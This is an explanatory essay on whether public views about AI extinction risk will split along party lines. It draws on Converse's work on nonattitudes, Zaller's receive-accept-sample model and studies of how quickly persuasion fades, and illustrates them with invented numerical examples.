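# Are public views on AI extinction risk too new and weakly held to polarize?

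## What does it mean to say that views on AI extinction are weak, or polarized?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause the death of all humans. People who take it seriously usually have in mind systems that exceed human abilities and that their makers can no longer control or switch off. Researchers had debated it for years, mostly among themselves, before it reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023.

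On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), in the New York Times, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The same day, the Los Angeles Times article *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also mentioned an open letter from two months earlier, in which Elon Musk and many others had asked for a pause in AI development. The organizers wanted more open discussion of the risk. According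 to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), their preamble said the statement was short because such concerns were difficult to voice. An announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can air without seeming eccentric.

Some people expect a public debate about AI extinction risk to harden opinion along party lines. Others reply that most people's views are too new and weak to harden, and that the public will go along with whatever it heard last. Both "weak" and "polarized" have several meanings, and whether the reply is right depends on which ones we use.

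### What makes an opinion weak

The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined a strong attitude in 1995 as one that resists change, stays stable over time, and influences both thought and action. Howe and Krosnick use the same definition in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*. An opinion can be weak in any of these ways.

The definition doesn't explain why some attitudes have these effects, and researchers have spent decades looking for features that accompany the effects. These features include importance, which is how much the attitude matters to the person, and certainty, which is how sure the person is of it. Researchers measure knowledge by how much someone can list about the subject, and accessibility by how quickly the attitude comes to mind, often with a timer. Extremity is how far the attitude is from the neutral point of the scale.

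Of these, importance is the best documented in politics. The more importance people attach to a policy opinion, the better that opinion predicts their vote. Those who attach the most importance to an issue form its "issue public", and they also seek out information about it, which strengthens their attitudes further. Howe and Krosnick describe a study in which women who favoured legal abortion received a letter about politicians working to restrict it. The letter made them more likely to give money to an organization that promised to resist. The prospect of gaining new rights had less effect than the threat of losing existing ones, and people who regard an issue as personally important respond most to such threats. An extinction warning is a threat, but it doesn't follow that many people regard it as personally important.

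The features of a strong opinion do not rise and fall together, so an opinion can't simply be called weak. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review in the Spanish Journal of Psychology, keeps to the older conclusion that they are best treated as distinct, and several of the experiments it covers show how much they can diverge. In one, by Barden and Petty, students read arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz, which the experimenters had made either very easy or very hard. The students believed that their score reflected how much thought they had given to the arguments. Those who took the easy quiz were more certain of their opinion and readier to act on it than those who took the hard one, though nothing suggests that they had thought any harder. The policy was new to all the students, yet some felt surer than others. Novelty limits what people know about an issue,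 but it is a much poorer guide to how sure they feel.

The same review adds features that researchers had neglected before 1995, including whether an attitude rests on moral conviction and whether it is tied to a group identity. An attitude could plausibly have either feature from the day a person first encounters a subject. People with strong attitudes can still be persuaded. Luttrell and colleagues found that the more people based their attitudes on morals, on topics such as recycling, the less practical arguments persuaded them and the more moral arguments did.

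### Answers with no opinion behind them

The weakest opinions are those that people form only when an interviewer asks for them. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that such opinions are common. He used data from the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, which asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should see to it that everybody can find a job, help cities build schools, or leave electric power and housing to private business.

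In Converse's panel, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side of a typical question in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about ten would have. Thirteen is what you would expect if only six of the twenty had fixed opinions and the other fourteen tossed a coin, since half of those fourteen would land on the same side twice by luck. Converse had no comparable panel of politicians, but he guessed from voting records that about eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side twice.

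Across the three interviews, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well, because four years leave more room for change than two. The only believable explanation Converse could find was that part of the public holds a perfectly stable opinion and everyone else answers as if at random, so a longer interval doesn't weaken the prediction further.

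Converse then tested his idea that people either held steady opinions or answered at random. He used the question about private business and housing, which he had picked in advance as the most likely to fit. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the correlation between the switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers should have been .00, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The people who gave the same answer in 1956 and 1958 would include both those with steady opinions and those who had repeated a random answer by chance, and for them he predicted a correlation of .47. The actual correlations were .004 and .49. His other questions fit less well, and he allowed for a small group of people who had really changed their minds. He still concluded that large portions of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians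 have fought over for years. Survey researchers came to use the term nonattitudes for answers given on the spot by people who had no opinion before they were asked.

Vague questions could also explain unstable answers, since they draw inconsistent answers even from people with firm views. To address this objection, Converse looked at respondents who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers to the same questions were much more stable. This suggests that the questions worked for people who cared about the subject, but it does not show that everyone else was guessing. Scholars have continued to debate how much of the instability is measurement error.

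People sometimes answer survey questions without having an opinion, partly because the situation seems to call for one. Howe and Krosnick report an experiment in which people gave their view of an environmental clean-up plan either aloud to the interviewer or on paper in a sealed ballot box. More people admitted to having no opinion when they answered in private, and the difference was largest among those with the least schooling. Interviews can also lead people to form opinions. People interviewed twice on the same topic are less likely to say they have no opinion the second time, perhaps because the first interview made them think about it.

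### Three things that go by the name of polarization

Commentators who call the public polarized may mean that there is a party gap, a difference between the parties in the share of supporters who give a particular answer. They may mean that opinion has spread towards both extremes, regardless of party. Or they may mean attitude polarization, in which people move further apart after receiving the same information. These can occur separately, as in this example of three invented towns. Each town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and half of each party trusts scientists. Everyone says whether they think AI could cause human extinction, reads the same newspaper article about it, and answers again.

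| Town | Democrats who agree at first | Republicans who agree at first | Residents with an extreme view, either way | Effect of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 60 | 40 | 0 of 200 | Nobody changes |
| Burton | 50 | 50 | 200 of 200 | Nobody changes |
| Colby | 50 | 50 | 0 of 200 | Agreement rises from 50 to 70 among the 100 who trust scientists and falls from 50 to 30 among the 100 who do not |

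Ashby has a party gap of 20 points, but its people hold only mild views, and the article doesn't push them further apart. In Burton, everyone is at one extreme or the other, regardless of party. Colby shows only attitude polarization. People who trust scientists are spread evenly across the parties there, so 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans still agree after the article, and a pollster who compared only the parties would report no change.

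Suppose the article had moved Ashby's Democrats from 60 to 70 and its Republicans from 40 to 50. The gap would still be 20 points, but both parties would have moved in the same direction by the same amount, which political scientists call parallel updating. A lasting gap is therefore not evidence that people reject what the other side tells them. A single poll cannot detect attitude polarization, because a researcher has to know what people thought before and after, and what they heard in between.

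Nonattitudes also make polls harder to interpret. Suppose a poll surveys 100 supporters of each party, and only 30 in each have a settled view. Of those 30, 27 Democrats and 3 Republicans agree with the extinction claim. The other 70 in each party answer at random, and 35 of them say they agree. The poll then finds 62 Democrats and 38 Republicans in agreement, a gap of 24 points, although the gap among people with settled views is 80 points. A small party gap may therefore mean that the parties agree, or that few of their supporters have formed an opinion. In the second case, the gap could widen a lot as people form opinions, even if nobody changes an existing one.

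### The argument, step by step

The reply to those who fear a partisan split runs roughly like this:

1. The issue is new. Most people first met the extinction claim in 2023 or later.
2. Because it is new, their views on it are weak.
3. People with weak views follow the latest message they have heard.
4. So the public does not polarize. A warning raises concern among Democrats and Republicans alike, a reassurance lowers it among both, and no lasting distance opens between them.

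In the last step of the argument, "polarize" mainly means a gap between the parties. But if the reasoning is sound, it also rules out attitude polarization, because everyone who hears the same message shifts their views in the same direction.

Converse's results only partly support the argument. His respondents gave unsteady answers about the proper roles of government and private business, one of the oldest disputes in American politics, so an issue does not have to be new for opinions on it to be weak. People with weak opinions lacked information or interest, and years of headlines need not provide either. During the televised hearings at the height of the campaign against domestic communism in the 1950s, 30 percent of a national sample could not name any member of Congress who was investigating communists. Views on AI extinction may likewise stay weak long after the claim has stopped being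 new, but a person who has taken an interest may already have a firm view.

Weak opinions do not necessarily follow the latest message. People who answer at random are not following any message, so their answers cancel out and the total stays roughly the same whatever they have been told. When people do follow the latest message, their answers shift together. Converse found random answers, on a question he chose partly because events in those years had done little to disturb opinion on it. An argument that relies on people following the latest message therefore needs separate evidence that they do.

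The argument assumes, without saying so, that the issue comes with no party or identity cue, meaning a signal of where a party, its leaders or some other group stands. Without a cue, a Democrat and a Republican who read the same warning have the same reasons to accept it. With one, they may see the latest message as coming from their own side or from the other. Such signals can be very short. Converse observed that in the 1960 presidential election, nearly the whole population learned that John F. Kennedy was a Catholic, and this affected to some degree the votes of even the least politically sophisticated Protestants and Catholics. It is also hard to predict which party will take which side. When British entry into the European Common Market was a new issue, observers often predicted the reverse of the line-up that Converse saw by 1964, with the Conservatives for entry and the Labour leadership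 against.

The argument also assumes that no older predisposition, meaning a long-held value or loyalty that people use to judge new messages, bears on the issue. In the Michigan panel, people's party attachments were far more stable than their answers on policy. Their answers on school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans, which concerned a group everybody could picture, were more stable than their answers on foreign aid. Someone with no opinion on a policy may therefore have a firm one about the people it affects or the people who propose it. The extinction claim was new to most of the public in 2023, but their feelings about scientists, technology companies, government regulation and the end of the world were not. If those feelings differ by party and people use them to judge what they hear, as John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model of opinion supposes, the same message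 can push two people with equally weak views in different directions.

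## How does the receive-accept-sample model predict drift in one case and polarization in another?

John Zaller offered a different explanation for the unstable survey answers that Converse had attributed to missing opinions. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) looked at people whom the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, had interviewed twice in 1980, six months apart. Both times, interviewers asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut its services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent could have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman thought that most of the people who switched had several conflicting opinions, whereas Converse would have counted most of them as having none.

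### How people answer a survey question

The basic unit of the model is the consideration, which Zaller and Feldman define as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. Someone who thinks of waste at the Pentagon when an interviewer asks about defence spending has called up a consideration, and it may well decide their answer. Zaller and Feldman hold that most people carry considerations on both sides of most issues. They took the idea partly from the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 people about equality. One interviewee, Vincent Sartori, thought that the rich were mostly undeserving but was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work, and he couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes.

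According to the model, people answer an interviewer's question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind (the response axiom), rather than by looking up a finished opinion. Considerations they have thought about recently come to mind more easily (the accessibility axiom). In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 percent in a group that was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most favoured. The extra question contained no information about communist reporters, so presumably it raised the figure by making people think about fairness.

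To observe considerations more directly, Zaller and Feldman used a pilot study that interviewed 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June about guaranteed jobs, aid to Black Americans, and government services. Some people answered first and then reported what had gone through their minds. Depending on the issue, between 36 and 48 percent of them showed some sign of conflict, such as giving reasons on both sides or calling the question tough. Others had to talk the question over before answering, which gave them more time to search their memories, and about 75 percent of them showed conflict. One teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention education.

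This evidence is rougher than the theory. Coders sorted the remarks by hand and disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of the cases that two of them checked. People's answers correlated with their remarks at about .70 when the remarks came after the answer and about .40 when they came before. Zaller and Feldman blamed coding errors for much of the difference, but people who have just given an answer may also look for reasons that fit it. Zaller and Feldman accepted that the correlations alone could not show that the remarks had caused the answers. They also reported a rival view from psychology, that people often recall an earlier judgement instead of building a new one from memory. If people do this with AI, someone who made up their mind on first hearing the extinction claim would be harder to move than the model implies.

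In Zaller's book, the probability that a person gives a liberal answer to a survey question is L/(L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations accessible to that person. Someone with three warnings about AI and one reassurance in mind will agree that it could cause extinction three times out of four. The rule fits best when people answer from a single consideration, which Zaller and Feldman expected of people who rarely think about an issue and have to answer a string of questions quickly.

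The same arithmetic explains why weakly held opinions on new issues move easily. If someone has stored one warning and then stores three dismissals, their chance of agreeing with the extinction claim drops from 100% to 25%. Someone who began with thirty warnings and stored the same three dismissals would still have about a 91% chance of agreeing. Whether everybody's opinions move in the same direction depends on which messages each person stores.

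### How messages get in

Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) added an account of where considerations come from. It has axioms on reception and resistance as well as on accessibility and response. Masaryk University's teaching handout *Zaller's RAS Model* lists all four.

Under the reception axiom, people who pay more attention to an issue are more likely to come across messages about it and take them in. Zaller measures this attention as political awareness, based on how many factual questions about politics a person can answer. Under the resistance axiom, people tend to reject arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

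The model's predictions depend mostly on that qualification. A Republican who hears that advanced AI might escape human control can't tell from the argument alone whether Republicans are supposed to believe it. To reject it for partisan reasons, she also has to learn which side is making the claim, and people who pay little attention to politics often don't. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais 2005), which tested the theory on a Canadian election, quotes Zaller's remark that this information arrives in "cueing messages". An argument and its party label can therefore reach different numbers of people. Experiments that attach party labels to arguments test this part of the model.

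Awareness therefore makes people more likely to hear a message and also more likely to reject it if it comes from the other side. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces Zaller's formula for the result:

P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance given reception)

The book gives each of the two probabilities a logistic form, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

P(reception) = 1 − 1 / (1 + f + exp(a₀ + a₁ × awareness))

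P(acceptance given reception) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀ − b₁ × awareness − b₂ × predisposition))

"Exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. A louder message has a higher a₀, and a₁ is positive because aware people hear more. The term f sets a minimum, since some messages reach even people who ignore politics. With f at 0.1, about 9 percent of the least aware still receive the message. In the second formula, a high predisposition score means the message suits the person's values, so b₂ is positive. For a message that meets resistance, b₁ is negative, because more aware people are better at spotting a conflict with their values. A two-sided debate needs one pair of these formulas for the warnings and another for the dismissals.

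People with more political awareness are more likely to hear a message from the other party but less likely to accept it, so the people easiest to move are often in the middle. The table shows invented numbers for such a message. Among people who hear it, 50 percent of those with low awareness, 30 percent of those with middle awareness, and 10 percent of those with high awareness accept it.

| Loudness of the message | Reception at low, middle and high awareness | Low awareness: changed | Middle: changed | High: changed |
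|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.02, 0.10, 0.50 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 | 10% | 15% | 9% |
| Very loud | 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 40% | 27% | 10% |

In the "ordinary" row, moderately aware people follow enough news to hear the message but often miss that it comes from the other side. Highly aware people hear it but reject it, and the least aware mostly never hear it. The highly aware move most when a message gets so little coverage that few other people hear it, and the least aware move most when it gets so much that nearly everyone does.

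### Leaders who agree and leaders who divide

Zaller derived two patterns from these axioms. Which one appears depends on whether elites agree. Elites, in his sense, are the politicians, officials, journalists and experts who supply most political messages. In the mainstream pattern, elites agree, so people hear no opposing cues and have little reason to resist, whatever their party. The most aware people take in the most messages, so support for the elites' position rises with awareness in both parties. In what Zaller calls the polarization pattern, elites divide along party lines. The most aware members of each party hear both sides but mostly accept their own side's messages, so the party gap widens with awareness. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* apply both patterns to war. Better-informed citizens support a war more when leaders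 unite behind it, and follow the leaders who share their political views when leaders split.

Zaller opens the book's chapter on *The mainstream and polarization effects* with President Nixon's televised announcement of wage and price controls in 1971, when inflation was close to 7 percent. The controls were a major departure from his administration's policy, and commentators across the political spectrum immediately praised them as necessary. A Republican and a Democrat who followed the news that week would both have heard mostly approval.

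Public opinion on the Vietnam War showed both patterns within a few years. Enns explains that Zaller used a survey question with three choices: pull out of Vietnam entirely, keep soldiers there but try to end the fighting, or take a stronger stand even if it meant invading North Vietnam. Zaller counted the last two as support for the war. He compared surveys from 1964, 1966, 1968 and 1970, and separated respondents into hawks and doves.

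In 1964 most political leaders backed the American commitment in Vietnam, and better-informed people were more likely to support it, whether they were hawks or doves. Prominent politicians then began to speak against the war, and Senator Fulbright's 1966 hearings gave them a national audience. Well-informed doves turned against the war early, while well-informed hawks largely stayed behind it. Zaller, in a passage that Enns quotes, wrote that the least informed hawks and doves acted alike, coming late both to supporting the war and to the arguments against it. Moderately aware hawks and doves also acted alike, rallying as the prowar message grew louder and beginning to abandon the war once the antiwar message was loud enough to reach them.

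So drift and polarization happened at the same time on the same issue. Hawks and doves with low or moderate awareness moved up and down together, which fits the argument that the public drifts, while those who followed the war closely moved apart.

The division into hawks and doves is a weak point in this evidence. Zaller had to impute it statistically, mostly from people's answers on subjects such as military strength and negotiation. By his own theory, such answers depend partly on what people have recently heard, so bad news from Vietnam could have made some respondents both oppose the war and look more dovish.

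Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, revisited the polarization pattern using a 2008 survey of registered voters that included twelve questions of political fact. Across eight issues, including the Iraq war, abortion, health insurance and global warming, well-informed people took their party's side most consistently. Among the best-informed quarter, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq also wanted the government to act on global warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. A person's view of the war doesn't logically determine their view of the climate, and Zaller thought people were adopting whole sets of positions from leaders they trusted. He conceded that a single survey can't rule out the possibility that informed people reason from shared values to similar conclusions.

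### The model applied to warnings about AI

An example with invented numbers shows how the model applies to AI extinction risk. Two parties, A and B, each have members at low, middle and high awareness. These members receive any message about AI with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

In phase one, people hear only warnings, from scientists whom nobody associates with a party. Everyone who receives a warning has a 0.5 chance of accepting it, because no party cue prompts them to resist it. In both parties, 10 percent of the least aware, 25 percent of the middle group and 45 percent of the most aware store a warning. Worry rises with awareness, but at each level of awareness it is the same in both parties. If scientists later issued reassurances, again with no party attached, worry would fall in both parties together. This is parallel updating, the outcome people expect when they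 say the issue is too new to polarize.

In phase two, Party A's leaders take up the warnings and Party B's leaders dismiss them, equally loudly. People still accept their own side's message half the time they hear it. They accept the other side's message with probability 0.5 at low awareness, 0.3 in the middle and 0.1 at high awareness, because more aware people are better at recognizing its source. A highly aware member of Party A hears each message with probability 0.9, and so stores an expected 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 warnings and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 dismissals. Warnings make up 0.45 out of 0.54, so the chance of agreeing with the extinction claim is 83 percent. For a highly aware member of Party B, it is 17 percent.

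| Awareness | Phase one: store a warning, both parties | Phase two: own side's message stored | Phase two: other side's message stored | Party A agrees | Party B agrees | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Middle | 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 63% | 38% | 25 points |
| High | 45% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 83% | 17% | 67 points |

Nobody in this example had a settled opinion to defend. The most aware members of the two parties end up 67 points apart because they recognized whose message they were hearing. In this model, weak, new opinions can polarize, but they don't in phase one because there are no opposed cues. Once those cues arrive, weak opinions even speed up the split, because a person with few stored considerations needs only a few more to shift their overall view.

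The gaps in the table assume that people remember only what they stored in phase two. If they remember the early warnings just as well as the later arguments, the gaps shrink to 0, 15 and 36 points. If phase two then lasts five times as long, the gaps become 0, 22 and 57 points. An early period of warnings without party labels therefore slows the split but doesn't stop it. The accessibility axiom weakens this effect further, since older warnings come to mind less easily than recent arguments.

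A national poll could miss much of this. If 60 percent of the public had low awareness, 30 percent were in the middle and 10 percent were highly aware, the overall gap would be about 14 points, even though the gap among the most aware tenth was 67 points. The poll would find an even smaller gap soon after phase two began, because after one warning and one dismissal, 81 percent of the least aware and half of the most aware would have stored neither message and could only guess.

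Reception doesn't affect the final percentages, because it multiplies both the warnings and the dismissals and so cancels out. A member of Party A who accepts half the warnings and a tenth of the dismissals will agree 83 percent of the time, whether they hear nine messages out of ten or two. The least aware people avoid the split in this example only because they can't tell which side a message comes from. If the party labels became so familiar that even they accepted just a tenth of the other side's messages, the gap between the parties' least aware members would also be 67 points. Low awareness therefore protects against polarization only while the cues are hard to learn. Most people will have that protection on an issue that hardly anyone associates with a party, but a presidential campaign about AI could remove it within weeks, without making anyone much better informed about AI.

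### What the evidence against the model shows

Ordinary surveys record people's opinions, and sometimes their political knowledge, but not which messages each person heard or rejected. In his chapter *Tests of the one-message model*, Zaller explains that he built the model to suit the limited data on attitude change in typical surveys. He inferred reception and acceptance from how opinion change varied with awareness. But different combinations can produce the same result. If 10 percent of a group changed its mind, perhaps 20 percent heard the message and half of them accepted it, or perhaps half heard it and a fifth of them accepted it. The first group would be open-minded but inattentive and the second attentive but hard to persuade, so they would react very differently to a more intense campaign.

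Dobrzynska and Blais tried to measure the two steps separately in Canada's 1988 election, which parties fought over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States. The Conservatives supported it, the Liberals and New Democrats opposed it, and news coverage was balanced. Many voters were unfamiliar with the agreement, which contained a lot of technical detail. The situation was close to phase two of the example above. About 80 people gave interviews on each of the campaign's 47 days, 3,609 in all. Dobrzynska and Blais counted people as having received the messages if they knew which parties and leaders wanted closer ties with the United States.

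About half the respondents passed. The pass rate was 65 percent among the most politically aware third and 30 percent among the least aware third, as the reception axiom implies. But the aware did not learn more than others as the campaign went on. The model did worse on acceptance. Among people who had received the messages, party loyalty and feelings about the United States strongly affected opinion on free trade, but no more for the aware than for the unaware. Among those predisposed against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell during the campaign by 0.66 for the least aware and by 0.55 for the most aware. Dobrzynska and Blais found this broadly consistent with work by the political scientist Paul Goren, who had examined thirteen other cases.

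The result is less damaging to the resistance axiom than it seems. Anyone who passed the reception test knew where the parties stood, which Zaller says is the information people need to resist, so we should not expect general political awareness to add much. The result does count against the idea that only political enthusiasts will split. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue is fiercely debated in a campaign, voters who receive the parties' messages can connect them to their own values, whatever their general awareness. They also note that Zaller's predictions vary with how intense and familiar a message is, and that he left the definitions of both somewhat ambiguous. They argue that this makes it too easy for a defender of the model to look at the results and then decide what kind of message it was.

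Enns questions Zaller's evidence from Vietnam. Zaller had four surveys, while Enns found 41 Gallup polls between 1965 and 1975 that asked whether people approved of the president's handling of the war. Enns had no measure of political knowledge, so he compared people by education. Approval among those with only elementary schooling rose and fell with approval among the college-educated (a correlation of .87), with no sign of a delay. Even from 1965 to 1968, when Zaller says the best-informed hawks and doves moved apart, approval among the most educated Democrats and Republicans moved together (a correlation of .84).

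To explain this, Enns argues that the proportion of messages on each side matters more for opinion change than the number. If the news carries 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones, a person who hears most of them and a person who hears a tenth of them both hear two liberal messages for every conservative one. When the mix changes, both people's opinions should change with it. Reception cancels out in the same way in phase two of the AI example. Enns accepts that people reject some of what they hear, and that well-informed partisans reject the most.

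His evidence supports parallel updating more strongly than it opposes polarization. A high correlation shows that two groups moved at the same time, but it does not measure the distance between them. Approving of a president's conduct of a war is also different from supporting the war, since a hawk could disapprove because he wanted more bombing. One exception in the Gallup series fits Zaller's model rather well. Republicans' answers shifted between 1968 and 1969, when Richard Nixon replaced Lyndon Johnson. The war had not changed much, but the president was now from their own party.

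Another objection is that people may not need leaders to tell them what to think. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, a critique of Zaller's model, reports that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the model's predictions, and that people can sometimes judge information without cues from party elites. If they can do that with AI, some may accept a warning that their own party's leaders dismiss. Others may reject a warning that no party has taken a position on, because it conflicts with their views on religion, business or government. The example above excluded that possibility by giving everyone the same acceptance rate in phase one.

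Zaller later criticised his book for what it left out, but he still thinks the core of the model is sound. He cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz as perhaps the firmest evidence so far that presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues. But Lenz also found that people give little weight to opinions adopted this way when they vote. A party gap on AI could therefore appear in polls while affecting few people's votes. If attitude strength is defined by its effect on behaviour, that would be a split in weak opinions.

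Zaller also came to think that he had paid too little attention to where cues come from. Politicians choose positions partly by guessing what voters will want, including wants that no poll has picked up. In 1963 John F. Kennedy believed that voters would turn him out of office if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief, although polls did not show such a strong commitment. In 1992 Zaller had explained the origin of party positions with a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where experts with a scientific outlook worked out policies that then spread to the public. By 2012 he thought that interest groups, activists, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians were more important in starting partisan policies.

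The warnings about AI extinction came largely from experts, much as policies did in Purple Land. Whether party leaders send opposing cues about them may depend less on this than on which groups each party relies on for support and what its politicians think voters will punish. The receive-accept-sample model takes party cues as given, so it can predict what happens to weak opinions after party leaders divide over AI, but not whether they will divide.

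## Do people with weak opinions follow the most recent message?

The claim that AI extinction risk is too new to divide the public depends on each new message displacing the one before it. Zaller's accessibility axiom suggests this would happen, since recent thoughts come to mind most easily. To test it, researchers have to control the order in which people hear messages and then question them again after a delay.

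### The same arguments in a different order

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested this in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) with two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law that Congress passed in 2001, and one on a proposal to limit urban growth. Some participants read arguments for and against in one sitting, while others read one side first and the other days or weeks later. When people read both sides together, the arguments tended to cancel out. When time passed in between, most people gave more weight to the side they had read last, because the effect of the earlier argument had faded.

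Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to think hard about each statement by asking how far it raised or lowered their support for the policy. Other participants judged only how dynamic the wording was. Unlike the others, those who thought hard about the first message mostly kept the view it gave them and discounted later messages.

A made-up case shows how much the order of messages can matter. Suppose half of a group agrees with the extinction claim before hearing any argument. A warning raises agreement by 10 points and a dismissal lowers it by 10. Casual readers lose 80 percent of any effect in three weeks. Careful readers lose none of it, but they argue against the second message, which halves its effect.

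| What people read | Casual readers who agree | Careful readers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and dismissal together | 50% | 50% |
| Warning, then dismissal three weeks later | 42% | 55% |
| Dismissal, then warning three weeks later | 58% | 45% |

Everyone in the table read the same two arguments, but in different orders. Casual readers' views differ by 16 points depending on the order, in favor of the argument they read last. Careful readers' views differ by 10 points, in favor of the one they read first. If nobody hears anything more for another three weeks, the gap among casual readers shrinks to about 3 points, while careful readers' views don't change.

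In experiments like these, people read what the researcher gives them, but outside the laboratory they can choose what to read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own information in an experiment on health care policy that ran over several sessions. In sharp contrast to earlier work, the first framing participants saw influenced them most, and they tended to reject later ones. Someone who happens to read a warning about AI and then seeks out similar material could end up with a stable opinion without ever considering the other side.

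### Answers from memory and running judgements

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, including Zaller, 2013) explains why some opinions fade and others last. It describes two ways people form opinions. In memory-based processing, people build an answer when someone asks, much as Zaller and Feldman described. In online processing (the term has nothing to do with the internet), people keep a running judgement, adjust it as each message arrives, and store only the result.

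Two people might read the same alarming article about AI. One keeps a running judgement, becomes slightly more worried, and forgets the article. A month later she tells a pollster that she is worried, though she can't say why. The other forms no judgement while reading, so he will tell the pollster he is worried only if he remembers something from the article.

The political scientist Milton Lodge and his colleagues devised a test of whether people rate candidates from memory or keep a running score as they read. In their 1996 version, participants gave their own views on a set of issues and then read where fictitious candidates stood on them. After a delay, participants listed as many of the candidates' positions as they could remember and then rated the candidates. If people answered from memory, the ratings should have matched the positions they could list. Instead, the ratings matched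 all the positions they had read, including those they had forgotten, so they had evidently been keeping score as they read.

Lodge's participants read all the positions at once, however, which voters never do. Mitchell repeated the procedure in 2012 over several weeks, with one new position and one new rating each week. Each week's position now dominated that week's rating, overriding the earlier ones. According to Hill and colleagues, her participants still kept a running judgement but didn't use it for their weekly ratings. So a person may have a summary opinion in memory and still answer based on this week's news.

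Hill and colleagues think memory-based processing is more common, because few people think carefully about political messages. They cite another experiment by Chong and Druckman, which used an internet sample and arguments about urban growth. Strong arguments changed opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. It lasted only in a small group with the highest scores on a test of "need for cognition", which measures how inclined people are to think hard about what they encounter.

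People who find AI extinction absorbing are more likely to think carefully about it. Others may form their views without weighing the arguments. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who lack the motivation to weigh a message rely on features such as the number of arguments or the speaker's credibility. The resulting attitude is weak, but it depends on who is speaking.

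### How quickly persuasion fades

The best-known measurement outside the laboratory comes from Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign in Texas. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with the campaign while it spent about $2 million on television and radio advertising. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, the advertising covered 20 media markets, the areas that local stations serve. In 18 of them, the researchers randomized when the advertisements started and how much television time each market got. Every day, interviewers asked voters which candidate they preferred, without mentioning the advertisements.

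In the weeks when the television advertisements ran, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The heaviest advertising gained him about 6 points, but that gain had also vanished before the March primary. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

The main television spot showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry said he was proud of Texas. It gave viewers few claims to dispute or reasons to remember. Voters also already had an opinion of their governor, which they could return to when the ad's effect wore off. Someone who had never thought about AI extinction before hearing a warning would have no earlier opinion, though they might fall back on a general feeling about technology or about people who predict disaster.

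The Texas study compared whole weeks, so it could not show how many days an advertisement's effect lasted. Hill and colleagues used daily data from the 2000 presidential race between George W. Bush and Al Gore, linking about 12,000 interviews to records of the advertisements that ran in each person's media market. Per viewing, an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times the impact of one from the previous six weeks. As a check, they looked for an effect among the seven percent of people who watched no television news and found none.

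Half of the advertisements' effect was gone after about four days, though the estimate ranges from two to eleven days depending on the curve fitted to the data. On every curve, most of the effect disappears early and a little lingers. Between 5 and 10 percent remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half of the effect was gone within one to two days, and Hill and colleagues found essentially no effect beyond five days. Few of those races had much early advertising, so a slowly fading effect would have been hard to detect.

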